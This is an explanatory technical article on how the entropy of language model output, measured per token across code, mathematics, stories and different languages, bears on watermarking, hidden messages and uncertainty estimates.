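# How the entropy of language model output affects watermarks, hidden messages and uncertainty estimates

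## Sampling, entropy and how it is measured

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures how uncertain the next token is. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability, as may happen after "The capital of France is", and higher when hundreds of tokens are plausible, as after "Once upon a time there was a".

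Three techniques depend on that random choice, so they work differently on low-entropy text than on high-entropy text. A watermark puts a statistical signal into a text so that someone with a secret key can later recognise the text as machine-written. Steganography hides a message inside text that looks ordinary. Uncertainty estimation treats a wide spread in a model's possible answers as a sign that its answer may be wrong.

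### From scores to a drawn token

At each step, the model outputs a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured three small models with vocabularies of roughly 50,000 to 152,000 tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution.

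Most systems reshape this distribution before they draw from it. The temperature, T, divides every score z before the softmax:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. The ranking of the tokens never changes. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and as T grows without limit, the tokens approach equal probability. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, gives an example with four tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. The top token's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.45 at T = 2.

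Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, defines the kept set as the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. The probabilities of these tokens are then rescaled to sum to 1. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, whereas top-p may keep one or two when the model is confident and a great many when it is not. Temperature is usually applied before top-p, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), so changing the temperature can change which tokens are kept. With p = 0.9, three of the four tokens in the example remain at T = 1, but only two at T = 0.5.

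Any method that works through how tokens are drawn depends on the distribution after all this reshaping. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermark, which is applied at that point.

### Three entropies

Shannon entropy is the average of −log p over all the tokens, with each token weighted by its own probability:

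H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. "Entropy" on its own normally means Shannon entropy, but work on watermarks also often uses two related measures.

Collision entropy is H₂ = −log₂ Σ p_i², where the sum is the probability that two independent draws give the same token. Min-entropy is H∞ = −log₂ (max p_i). It depends only on the probability of the most likely token, which is how often somebody would be right by always guessing that token. Shannon entropy is never smaller than collision entropy, which is never smaller than min-entropy. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out this ordering for the whole family of entropies. The three are equal when all the possible tokens are equally likely. Otherwise they can differ a lot, as the figures below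 (in bits) show.

| Next-token distribution | Shannon entropy | Collision entropy | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain: 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Four-way tie: 0.25 each | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Long tail: one token at 0.5, 500 tokens at 0.001 each | 5.48 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

With the long tail, half of the draws give the top token, which contributes 1 bit, and the other half give one of the rare tokens, which contributes log₂ 1000, or about 9.97 bits. The average is 5.48 bits, the same as an equally likely choice among about 45 tokens. But someone who always guesses the top token is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time in the four-way tie. The long tail therefore has much higher Shannon entropy than the tie but lower min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely token.

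*Notes for Lecture 17* (Trevisan and Roch, 2005) gives an extreme example. A source produces strings of n binary digits. It returns all zeros except with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, when it returns any other string with equal probability. The Shannon entropy grows in proportion to n, so it can be made arbitrarily large by using longer strings, yet in practice an observer would see only zeros. A procedure that needs nearly uniform random bits can get none from such a source. Trevisan and Roch therefore use min-entropy, H∞, which guarantees that no single outcome has a probability above 2 to the power −H∞.

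Ordinary language models are nowhere near that extreme, but their Shannon entropy is still clearly higher than their collision entropy. Li and colleagues found it to be 1.61, 1.60 and 1.57 times as high on GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, even though Shannon entropy fell from 3.80 to 2.34 nats per token across the three models. All three are small, so the ratio may not hold for the large models that people now use.

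Raising the temperature raises all three entropies of a single next-token distribution, unless its tokens are already equally likely. In the four-token example, the Shannon entropy is 0.69 bits at T = 0.5, 1.39 at T = 1 and 1.78 at T = 2. Truncation lowers entropy. In Srivastava's illustration, keeping the top 20 of 100 equally likely tokens lowers it by 2.3 bits. The effect of top-p depends on the shape of the distribution. At p = 0.9, a common setting, the four-way tie loses no entropy. The long-tailed distribution keeps its top token and 400 of the rare ones, and its entropy drops from 5.48 bits to 4.83. The near-certain distribution keeps only one token, so its entropy drops to zero. Top-p can therefore remove all the remaining randomness from text that had little to begin with.

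A more intuitive form of the same information is the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, picture writing as a walk down a tree of possible texts. If a text of N tokens has total entropy H in nats, the branching factor is

B = exp(H / N)

and an evenly branching tree with B options at every step would have the same total uncertainty. For single steps the near-certain distribution gives 1.18, the four-way tie gives 4 and the long tail about 45. In their measurements B went as low as 1.2 for models with extra training to follow requests. It is an average, though, and hides where the branching happens. Yang and colleagues give the example of two sets of two-token texts, one with two equal options at each step, the other with four equal options at the first step and none at the second. Both have a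 branching factor of 2.

### Entropy, surprise, perplexity and diversity

People often use one word for four different things here.

Entropy is a property of the distribution a token is drawn from, so it is fixed before the draw. It describes the model, not the event the model is writing about. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 to flip a coin. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but the model's entropy was 0.0002 bits, and it answered "heads" every time. When they specified a fair coin, the entropy rose only to 0.0083 bits.

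The surprise of a sampled token is −log p, where p is the token's probability. Under the near-certain distribution, the surprise is 0.04 bits in 97 draws out of 100 and 6.64 bits in the other three. The average, 0.24 bits, is the entropy of the distribution. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), a paper on the theory of watermarking, calls the surprise of a whole text its "empirical entropy" and interprets it as the number of random bits used to generate the text. Two texts generated from the same prompt can have very different empirical entropies.

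The surprise of drawn tokens averages out to entropy, so researchers can estimate entropy from those tokens alone, without summing over the vocabulary at each step. Yang and colleagues show that average surprise and average entropy converge as a text grows. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the spread of the estimate shrank to a practical level within roughly 20 tokens, and Yang and colleagues recommend the full sum for shorter outputs. The probabilities must come from the distribution that the software drew from, which providers do not always report. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), the OpenAI interface and vLLM typically return log-probabilities for temperature 1 whatever temperature the user has set.

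Providers also tend to report probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Toney-Wails and Wails had the top 20 and treated the rest as a single extra token. They expected this to underestimate the entropy slightly. That is reasonable for peaked distributions, but for the long-tailed distribution above, the same method would give 1.2 bits instead of 5.48.

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average surprise per token on a text, normally one the model did not write, and it measures how well the model predicts that text. A model can have low entropy and high perplexity if it gives most of the probability to the wrong tokens. For example, if the next word in a newspaper article is one to which the near-certain distribution gives a probability of 0.01, the entropy is 0.24 bits and the surprise is 6.64 bits. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek,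 2026) computed average surprise and average entropy for four models on real English. With long contexts, the two agreed closely for three of the models. For the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the entropy was systematically smaller, so its distributions were narrower than its success at prediction warranted. Perplexity is therefore an uncertain guide to a model's entropy when it generates its own text.

Diversity is a property of a collection of finished outputs, and it can be high even when every step is nearly certain. Srivastava had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct predict the next token for each of 200 passages from four books, at a temperature of 0.1. The average collision probability within a passage corresponded to an entropy of 0.14 bits. Pooling the 200 distributions into one gave a collision entropy of 5.65 bits, because the likely next token differed between passages. A varied vocabulary therefore does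 not show that the individual steps had much entropy for a watermark to use.

The entropy of all the texts a model might write in answer to one prompt is the sum, over positions, of the average next-token entropy at each position. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) uses this rule to sort prompts by entropy. The entropy at each position has to be averaged because it depends on the tokens already chosen. This dependence allows a higher temperature to lower the total, as Mattei and Loureiro show with a two-token example. The first token is close to a coin flip (0.51 against 0.49). The slightly likelier option leads to another near coin flip, and the other option leads to an almost certain token. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 makes both coin flips more even, but it also makes the model more likely to choose the option that leads to the almost certain token,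 and the total falls from 1.55 bits to 1.54. The example shows that the rule of thumb that a higher temperature gives more varied texts has exceptions, but the effect here is tiny, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters in real models.

### Per token, per character, per sentence

Reports of entropy use different units, and the conversions are simple arithmetic:

- bits = nats × 1.44
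- entropy per character = entropy per token ÷ characters per token
- entropy per sentence = average entropy per token × tokens in the sentence

Scheibner and colleagues report that English text has about 4 or 5 characters per token, and 4.79 for the OLMo 2 1B model on a large collection of web pages. A text with 2 bits of entropy per token therefore has 0.42 bits per character at 4.79 characters per token, and a 25-token sentence has 50 bits.

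The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose two models assign the same probabilities to the same sentences, with a total entropy of 50 bits, but one tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) splits a sentence into 20 tokens and the other splits it into 40. The first model then has 2.5 bits per token and the second has 1.25, even though their total entropy is the same. A tokenizer's fertility, the number of tokens it produces for a given amount of text, varies a lot between languages. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing raw branching factors across model families. They add that longer tokens tend to make the branching factor smaller, but in this example longer tokens make it larger because the total entropy is fixed.

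Entropy rates are also misleading for short texts. An entropy rate is a limit for very long sequences, and *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026), a paper on learned representations of text, cautions that a given sentence need not have that much entropy per token. For example, a one-line answer may have all of its entropy in its first word.

### Meaning and wording

None of these measures can tell a choice between two answers from a choice between two ways of putting the same answer. To separate them, group the possible texts by meaning. If each text has exactly one meaning, then

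H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording given meaning)

The joint entropy of text and meaning equals H(text) plus the entropy that remains in the meaning once the text is known, which is zero because the text determines the meaning. It also equals H(meaning) plus the entropy that remains in the text once the meaning is known. The entropy over meanings therefore can never exceed the entropy over texts, as *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) states in a lemma. The argument applies to any property that the text determines. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* splits the entropy of a text in the same way into the entropy of its length and the entropy of the content given the length.

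Suppose we ask two models for the capital of France. The first answers "Paris" or "It is Paris" with equal probability, and the second answers "Paris" or "Rome" with equal probability. Both have 1 bit of entropy over texts. The first model's two answers mean the same thing, so its entropy over meanings is 0, while the second model's is 1 bit. A third model that answers "Paris" a quarter of the time, "It is Paris" a quarter of the time and "Rome" half the time has 1.5 bits of entropy over texts, of which 1 bit comes from meaning and half a bit from wording.

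The entropy over meanings is called semantic entropy. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates it from a small number of sampled answers and assumes that each answer has exactly one meaning. Real answers are sometimes ambiguous, so some uncertainty about the meaning remains after reading the text, and the two terms on the right then add up to more than H(text). The split also depends on how finely one chooses to distinguish meanings. Counting "Paris" and "Paris, on the Seine" as two meanings instead of one moves entropy from one term to the other without changing the total.

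A watermark uses a secret key to influence the choice among tokens, whether they differ in meaning or only in wording. A hidden message replaces the random bits that would have selected the tokens with its own bits. According to Li and colleagues, the number of tokens it needs is therefore about its length in bits divided by the entropy per token. An uncertainty estimate needs only the entropy over meanings, and variation in wording adds noise to it.

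## How entropy differs between code, mathematics and prose

Language model output has far less entropy per token in code than in stories. In the measurements below, 100 tokens of GPU code from one OpenAI model have roughly 6 to 8 bits of entropy in total, whereas 100 tokens of a story from a model with extra training have about 110. In mathematical reasoning, most tokens are nearly certain, and only a minority have several plausible options. Entropy also depends on a token's position in the text and on the model's training. A base model is trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model is then trained further to follow requests.

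### Code

Programming languages have a strict grammar, which makes much of a program predictable from what comes before it. After "for (int i = 0;" in C, the next token is almost certain to be "i", because the loop's condition normally tests the variable just introduced. A comparison sign comes next, then the loop's limit, a semicolon, the increment and a closing bracket, and only the limit can vary much. A programmer can call a variable almost anything the first time, but every later use must repeat the name exactly. A long name such as "output_channel_stride" takes several tokens, and on later uses the first token usually determines the rest. Most of the remaining entropy lies in choices such as which algorithm to use, what to name things and what to write in the comments.

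Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search*, measured this for programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). They asked two models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's programming model Qwen3-Coder-Next, to write seven common operations, such as matrix multiplication, in each of six programming languages. The prompts for each operation differed only in the language requested. For each program, the researchers averaged the Shannon entropy over all the code tokens.

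With gpt-oss-120b, mean entropy over the seven operations was 0.058 per token in CUDA, Nvidia's widely used GPU language, and 0.099 in TVM IR, the internal language of the TVM compiler. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the means were 0.101 and 0.160. TVM IR had higher entropy for every operation and both models, but the gap varied a lot. With gpt-oss-120b, entropy for the softmax function was 0.071 in CUDA and 0.076 in TVM IR, while for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, it was 0.044 in CUDA and 0.121 in TVM IR.

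Redko and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm. The branching factor is 1.06 if they used natural logarithms (0.058 nats is 0.084 bits) and 1.04 if they used base 2, so the model had barely more than one option per token in either case. They also do not give the temperature for this measurement, which could matter more. They generated code at a temperature of 0.1 in their main experiments, and if they also computed the entropies at that setting, the values would be much lower than at a temperature of 1.

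Redko and colleagues suggest that TVM IR leaves more choice than CUDA because the models were trained on less of it, since it is rarer in The Stack, a large collection of public code. They acknowledge that their measurement fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. If they are right, the entropy of code in a language depends on how much of it the model was trained on as well as on how strict the language's grammar is.

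Grammar also cannot explain why models repeat themselves where the programming language allows many choices. In a separate test, Redko and colleagues asked models for CUDA programs for ten input sizes, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The best values for some settings in these programs, such as the size of the blocks into which the work is divided, depend on the input size, but the models mostly reused a few common values. For matrix multiplication, three values covered up to 78% of the programs.

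Published figures for code measure how well models predict existing programs, not the entropy of their own output. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better on average. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and newer models have gone below 0.8. The text was code that the models had not seen in training (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). These values are around ten times those for GPU code, but existing programs contain many decisions that a model would not have made. The figures also describe models before the later stages of training, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement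 learning that follows. A model's output could therefore become much more predictable without changing the published figures.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov computed the perplexity of the base versions of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, and found that the three sets of scores correlated strongly. Models that predict code well tend to predict prose well too, even though the two kinds of text leave very different amounts of choice. Low perplexity on code therefore doesn't show that a model specializes in code.

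### Mathematics

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of each token in this reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B the questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and collected more than a million tokens at a temperature of 1.0.

Just over half of the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model had almost no choice at those positions. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. Wang and colleagues do not state the logarithm's base, but if the entropies are in nats, 0.672 is just under the entropy of a fair coin flip (0.693).

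These figures imply an average entropy of at least 0.134 over all the tokens, because a fifth of them have at least 0.672 each, even if the rest have zero entropy. That is more than twice the mean for CUDA code from gpt-oss-120b, if both papers used the same logarithm base. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and the temperature for the code is unknown.

The high-entropy tokens tend to be words that affect where the argument goes next. Wang and colleagues ranked the tokens that occurred more than 100 times by their average entropy. Words such as "however", "wait", "thus", "suppose" and "since", which open a new step, change direction or introduce an assumption, ranked near the top. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions ranked near the bottom. As in the C loop, once an expression has begun, its form largely determines how it continues.

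To test whether the high-entropy positions matter for the answer, Wang and colleagues set the temperature separately for tokens above and below the 0.672 threshold. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy much more for high-entropy tokens than for the others. Raising it also worked far better for high-entropy tokens, since raising it for the others could turn the output into nonsense. Some randomness is therefore useful at the high-entropy positions, while extra randomness elsewhere mostly introduces errors.

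### Stories, news and factual answers

Yang and colleagues made the widest comparison of prose by measuring branching factors. They drew 50 outputs for each prompt at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For short outputs they computed the entropy at every step over the tokens that top-p kept, and for long ones they used the average surprise. They averaged the results over the 50 outputs, took the exponential, then averaged over prompts. Top-p truncation makes the branching factors lower than they would be for the full distributions.

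They used five tasks:

- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions
- news articles, which the model had to continue from their opening words
- stories, which the model had to write from 11 plots by human authors
- Cognac, in which the model writes about a topic while avoiding certain words
- random strings, which the model had to continue although they had no meaning

The articles came from the BBC and dated from January to July 2024, after the training data for the Llama models ended.

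Stories leave a language model a lot of choice about the next token. In one set of models, the base version had a branching factor of 4.05 on stories, or about 2.0 bits per token. The most heavily trained versions had a branching factor of 2.17, or about 1.1 bits per token.

Answers to exam questions have much lower entropy than stories. On the science and engineering questions in MMLU, where the models reasoned in writing before answering, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base model Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its instruction-tuned version, or about 0.39 and 0.36 bits per token. The difference from stories is partly due to the temperature of 0.6 that Yang and colleagues used for these measurements. The figures cover both the reasoning and the answer. An answer without reasoning can be even more predictable, as GPT-4.1's coin flips were.

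Yang and colleagues present their results for news as curves, so they are hard to compare exactly with those for fiction. The curves show that including a longer excerpt from the article in the prompt generally lowered the branching factor, presumably because it left fewer ways to continue. In Cognac, however, a longer list of forbidden words raised the branching factor.

Scheibner and colleagues had the small model OLMo 2 1B predict human-written web pages, Wikipedia articles and poems, and found a much higher average surprise per character for the poems. Its predictions for web pages and articles kept improving as it was given more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, but its predictions for poems seemed to level off. This does not prove that poetry is inherently less predictable than other text, because, as Scheibner and colleagues caution, the differences may also reflect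 how much of each genre was in the models' training data.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning affected the branching factor of the Llama models more than anything else Yang and colleagues varied, including model size, model generation and the amount of information in the prompt. Base models generally had two to five times the branching factor of their instruction-tuned versions, and up to ten times for random strings.

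The gap between base models and strongly tuned ones was often widest at the start of the output, where the branching factor was about 12 for base models and about 1.2 for tuned ones. The corresponding entropies were about 3.6 and 0.26 bits per token, so a tenfold difference in branching factor was an almost fourteenfold difference in entropy.

Instruction-tuned models often open with a stock phrase such as "Sure", and Yang and colleagues suspect that such openings explain much of the effect. On this view, a base model can already continue a helpful answer predictably, and tuning mainly makes it start one. To test this, they let the base model Llama-3-70B write most of the text, but whenever its most likely token had a low probability, the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor of the base model then fell quickly on general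 requests and more slowly on MMLU. A few inserted words can therefore reproduce much of the effect of tuning, although the experiment does not show that tuning works the same way inside the model.

The effect was weaker in OLMo-2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute also publishes versions from intermediate stages of training, so Yang and colleagues could measure the effects of two stages separately on the story task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one preferable to the other. Fine-tuning lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% from fine-tuning. If each percentage is relative to the stage before,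 the base models had about 2.2 and 1.6 times the branching factor of the final ones. These ratios are at or below the bottom of the usual range, which suggests that the effect depends on the training recipe as well as on the stage.

The narrower distributions also make instruction-tuned models less sensitive to the sampling settings. Yang and colleagues compared accuracy on MMLU's science questions at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9 with accuracy at a temperature of 1.0 and no truncation. The base model Llama-3-70B dropped from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the instruction-tuned version dropped only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B lost more accuracy in both versions, with the instruction-tuned model falling from 63.0% to 50.5% and the base model from 54.0% to 37.0%. Raising the temperature therefore probably adds less entropy to a tuned model than to a base model, but accuracy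 measures this only indirectly.

### Position in the text

Yang and colleagues also computed the branching factor at every fifth token of the output. It usually fell as the text grew longer, in both base and instruction-tuned models. It fell even when the prompt was a random string, so progress towards the end of a meaningful argument cannot be the explanation.

Yang and colleagues then replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of the model's output with the same number of random tokens and had the model continue from there. The branching factor jumped at that point and then generally fell again as the model kept writing. Since the model itself hadn't changed, the fall seems to come from the model conditioning on its own earlier output. Instruction tuning lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper. Yang and colleagues do not claim that the branching factor falls at every token, and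 they leave the mechanism open.

Unexpected information in the middle of a task can also raise entropy. In one test, a model acting as an agent had a plan and then received a message about its progress. In the warehouse scenario, the message said either that the robot had reached the corridor or that a cart was blocking it. Messages that upset the plan led to a higher branching factor than messages that confirmed it, though the increase was small for the most heavily tuned models and sometimes close to zero.

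Some of the decline may come from having more context. Scheibner and colleagues found that human text also becomes easier to predict with longer contexts, as a growing share of the tokens in web pages became almost perfectly predictable. No model wrote those pages, so a model conditioning on its own output cannot be the reason. The experiment with random tokens shows that context must also be coherent, or at least expected, to have this effect.

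Entropy changes with position in a text, so comparing averages over texts of different lengths can be misleading. Reasoning models write long passages, which would lower their average even if they were no more predictable than other models at any given position. Yang and colleagues therefore cut the outputs to the same length before comparing them on MMLU. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning still had a lower branching factor than ordinary instruction-tuned models at every length.

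### Reinforcement learning

Much recent training of reasoning models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Wang and colleagues found that this training changes entropy selectively rather than removing it everywhere.

They trained the base model Qwen3-14B in this way and had the finished model write 16 answers to each question in six sets of mathematics problems. They then computed the entropy at every position in those answers under the base model, the finished model and several versions in between, and marked the 20% of positions with the highest entropy for each version. The base model and the finished model shared 86.67% of these positions, compared with the 20% expected by chance, so training left most of the high-entropy positions unchanged.

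Training changed how much entropy those positions had. Positions with high entropy in the base model tended to gain more, while low-entropy positions barely changed. This result may depend on the algorithm, DAPO, which includes a rule that lets unlikely tokens gain probability more easily. Wang and colleagues say the rule raises entropy mainly at the uncertain positions. Other forms of reinforcement learning may not do the same.

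Wang and colleagues also trained models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with using all tokens, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by 11.04 percentage points on the 2025 AIME questions and by 7.71 points on the 2024 questions. It made little difference for Qwen3-8B. Using only the other 80% of tokens made the results much worse and lowered the overall entropy. Two models with the same starting point and training problems can therefore end up with different entropy, depending on which tokens contribute to the training.

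Reinforcement learning from human preferences had a different effect on stories. Yang and colleagues measured publicly released models from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, lowered it to 2.17, as did DPO. The reduction was smaller with a version of DPO that repeatedly collects preferences on the model's newest outputs.

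The two sets of results are compatible because they cover different tasks and rewards, and a mathematics problem with one correct answer can still have many routes to it. In the story models, too, most of the loss happened before reinforcement learning, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because imitation pushes probability towards the single token in the example, which removes alternatives at the uncertain positions.

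### Model output and human writing

The entropy of a model's text is easy to compute because the model supplies the probabilities. Nobody has the probabilities behind human writing, so researchers must estimate its entropy indirectly, and the estimate depends heavily on the method.

One way to estimate the entropy of human text is to average a language model's surprisal over it, meaning the negative log of the probability the model assigns to each token. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token with this method. At 3 to 4 characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, in line with Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit. As Scheibner and colleagues explain, the result is an upper bound on the true entropy, since an imperfect model has a higher average surprisal than a perfect one would. They also found that three of their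 four models agreed almost exactly on web text once the context exceeded 1,000 characters, so the estimate then depends little on the choice of model.

The exponential of 2.56 is 12.9, close to the branching factor of about 12 that Yang and colleagues found for base models at the start of an output. Stories from instruction-tuned models, at 2.17, are far below both. This suggests that base models can begin a text with nearly as much variety per token as human writing, and that tuned models have much less. The comparison is rough because the tokenizers and kinds of text differ, and top-p sampling lowers only the models' figures.

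The other method counts n-grams, which are sequences of n symbols. If the same few symbols almost always follow a given sequence, the entropy is low. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, applied this method to a collection of American English and to essays by 18 models on topics such as countries, animals and apples. The estimate was 0.716 bits per word for written English, 1.255 for spoken English and 0.574 to 0.618 for the models, depending on which temperatures it included.

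The difference is in the same direction as in the comparison above, but the values can't be compared directly with model-based ones. At about 1 bit per character, a five-letter word and the space after it would have about 6 bits, more than eight times the n-gram figure for written English. Scharringhausen's remarks on sample size assume an alphabet of about 45 characters, so the counts may be of characters, not words, which would bring the figure much closer to Shannon's.

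There are deeper reasons why the two methods disagree:

- **Context.** Scharringhausen's counts use sequences of at most six symbols and extrapolate from there. A language model can use thousands of tokens, including the prompt.
- **Direction of error.** With 45 characters there are about 8 billion possible sequences of six, so most of them never occur in a corpus of this size. Many of the others occur only once, which makes the symbol that follows look certain. The n-gram estimate is then too low, whereas a model's average surprise on human text is too high.
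- **What varies.** The counts pool essays from many models on the same list of topics, so repeated phrases across essays lower the estimate. The entropy of a next-token distribution concerns the choice at one step of one text.

N-gram counts can show that a collection of texts is repetitive, but they do not measure how much choice a model had when it drew each token. For Mistral's models, the n-gram entropy estimate rose only from 0.450 to 0.475 when the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, although raising the temperature flattens every next-token distribution. At 1.5 the estimate was below zero, which is impossible for a real entropy.

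### The figures side by side

The table converts the measurements to branching factors, with values for both base 2 and natural logarithms where the base is unknown. The figure for mathematics is the lower limit derived above. Tokenizers and sampling settings differ between the rows, so small differences mean little, but the gap between code and stories is too large to result from the choice of logarithm.

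| Text | Model | Temperature, top-p | Branching factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU code, CUDA | gpt-oss-120b | unknown | 1.04–1.06 | Redko and colleagues |
| GPU code, TVM IR | gpt-oss-120b | unknown | 1.07–1.10 | Redko and colleagues |
| GPU code, CUDA | Qwen3-Coder-Next | unknown | 1.07–1.11 | Redko and colleagues |
| GPU code, TVM IR | Qwen3-Coder-Next | unknown | 1.12–1.17 | Redko and colleagues |
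| Mathematical reasoning | Qwen3-8B | 1.0, unknown | at least 1.10–1.14 | Wang and colleagues |
| Science exam answers | Llama-3-70B, base | 0.6, 0.9 | 1.31 | Yang and colleagues |
| Science exam answers | Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | 0.6, 0.9 | 1.28 | Yang and colleagues |
| Science exam answers | Llama-70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 0.6, 0.9 | 1.23 | Yang and colleagues |
| Stories | base | 1.0, 0.9 | 4.05 | Yang and colleagues |
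| Stories | after supervised fine-tuning | 1.0, 0.9 | 2.35 | Yang and colleagues |
| Stories | after PPO or DPO | 1.0, 0.9 | 2.17 | Yang and colleagues |
| News | Llama-2 and Llama-3 | 1.0, 0.9 | gap: curves only | Yang and colleagues |
| Everyday code, such as Python | – | – | gap | – |
| Short factual answers | – | – | gap | – |
| Human text (a model's surprise) | – | no sampling | 12.9 | *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* |

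All the models in the table have open weights. For closed models, outsiders depend on the probabilities the provider returns. Toney-Wails and Wails point out that these cover only the token sequence the model produced, whereas the entropy of a multi-token answer depends on every sequence it could have produced.

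## How entropy differs between languages

The entropy of a model's output also depends on the language it writes in, but the ranking of languages can change depending on whether we measure entropy per sentence or per token. If a sentence has 40 bits of entropy in both English and Hindi but takes 20 tokens in English and 40 in Hindi, the entropy per token is 2 bits in English and 1 bit in Hindi.

Languages differ in how they form words, how freely they order them, how many synonyms they have and what script they use. Tokenizers also split some languages into smaller pieces than others, and models see far more of some languages in training. Some of these differences change the total entropy of a sentence, while others mostly change how many tokens that entropy is spread over. Much of the evidence comes from word counts in human writing, which do not measure a model's next-token entropy.

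### Word formation

The English phrase "from your houses" is one word in Turkish, "evlerinizden", which consists of "ev" (house) and endings for the plural, "your" and "from". A Turkish writer makes the same choices as an English writer but fits them into one word, so each word has more entropy. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) found the highest word entropy in Turkish, followed by Spanish and then English, and attributed this order to how the three languages build words.

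Bentz, Alikaniotis and colleagues (2017), in *The Entropy of Words*, covered far more languages, 1,259 in all. They used translations of the Bible, the proceedings of the European Parliament and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so that the content would be the same in each language. They counted any string of letters between spaces as a word and estimated two kinds of entropy:

- **Unigram entropy** ignores context. It is the entropy of a word drawn at random from the text.
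- **The entropy rate** takes the preceding text into account. At each position, the researchers looked for the longest run of words that had already occurred earlier. Long repeats mean that the text is predictable. In the opening of Genesis, for example, their English text has "and the earth" twice in a row, and the second occurrence lowers the estimate.

Across languages, unigram entropy, which ignores context, averaged about 9 bits per word, and the entropy rate, which accounts for context, averaged about 6. Each had a standard deviation of about 1 bit. The two had a correlation of 0.96, so languages with higher unigram entropy also tend to have a higher entropy rate.

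A language with higher entropy per word does not necessarily have higher entropy per sentence. *The Word Entropy of Natural Languages* (Bentz and Alikaniotis, 2016) gives entropy rates of 8.35 bits per word for Finnish and 6.32 for English. At those rates, 100 words of English have 632 bits of entropy, as would a Finnish translation of about 76 words. Translations into Finnish do tend to have fewer words, because Finnish has no articles and often uses endings where English uses prepositions.

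Word formation adds entropy to a sentence only when the grammar requires information that another language leaves out. In Turkish, the form of a past-tense verb can show whether the writer witnessed an event or heard about it, which adds at most 1 bit per verb. Agreement between words adds almost nothing. Bentz and Alikaniotis point out that English "the" corresponds to six German forms, a choice of 2.6 bits if all six are equally likely. But a German article has to match its noun, so choosing "die" rules out many of the nouns that could follow. This lowers the noun's entropy by about as much as the choice of article added.

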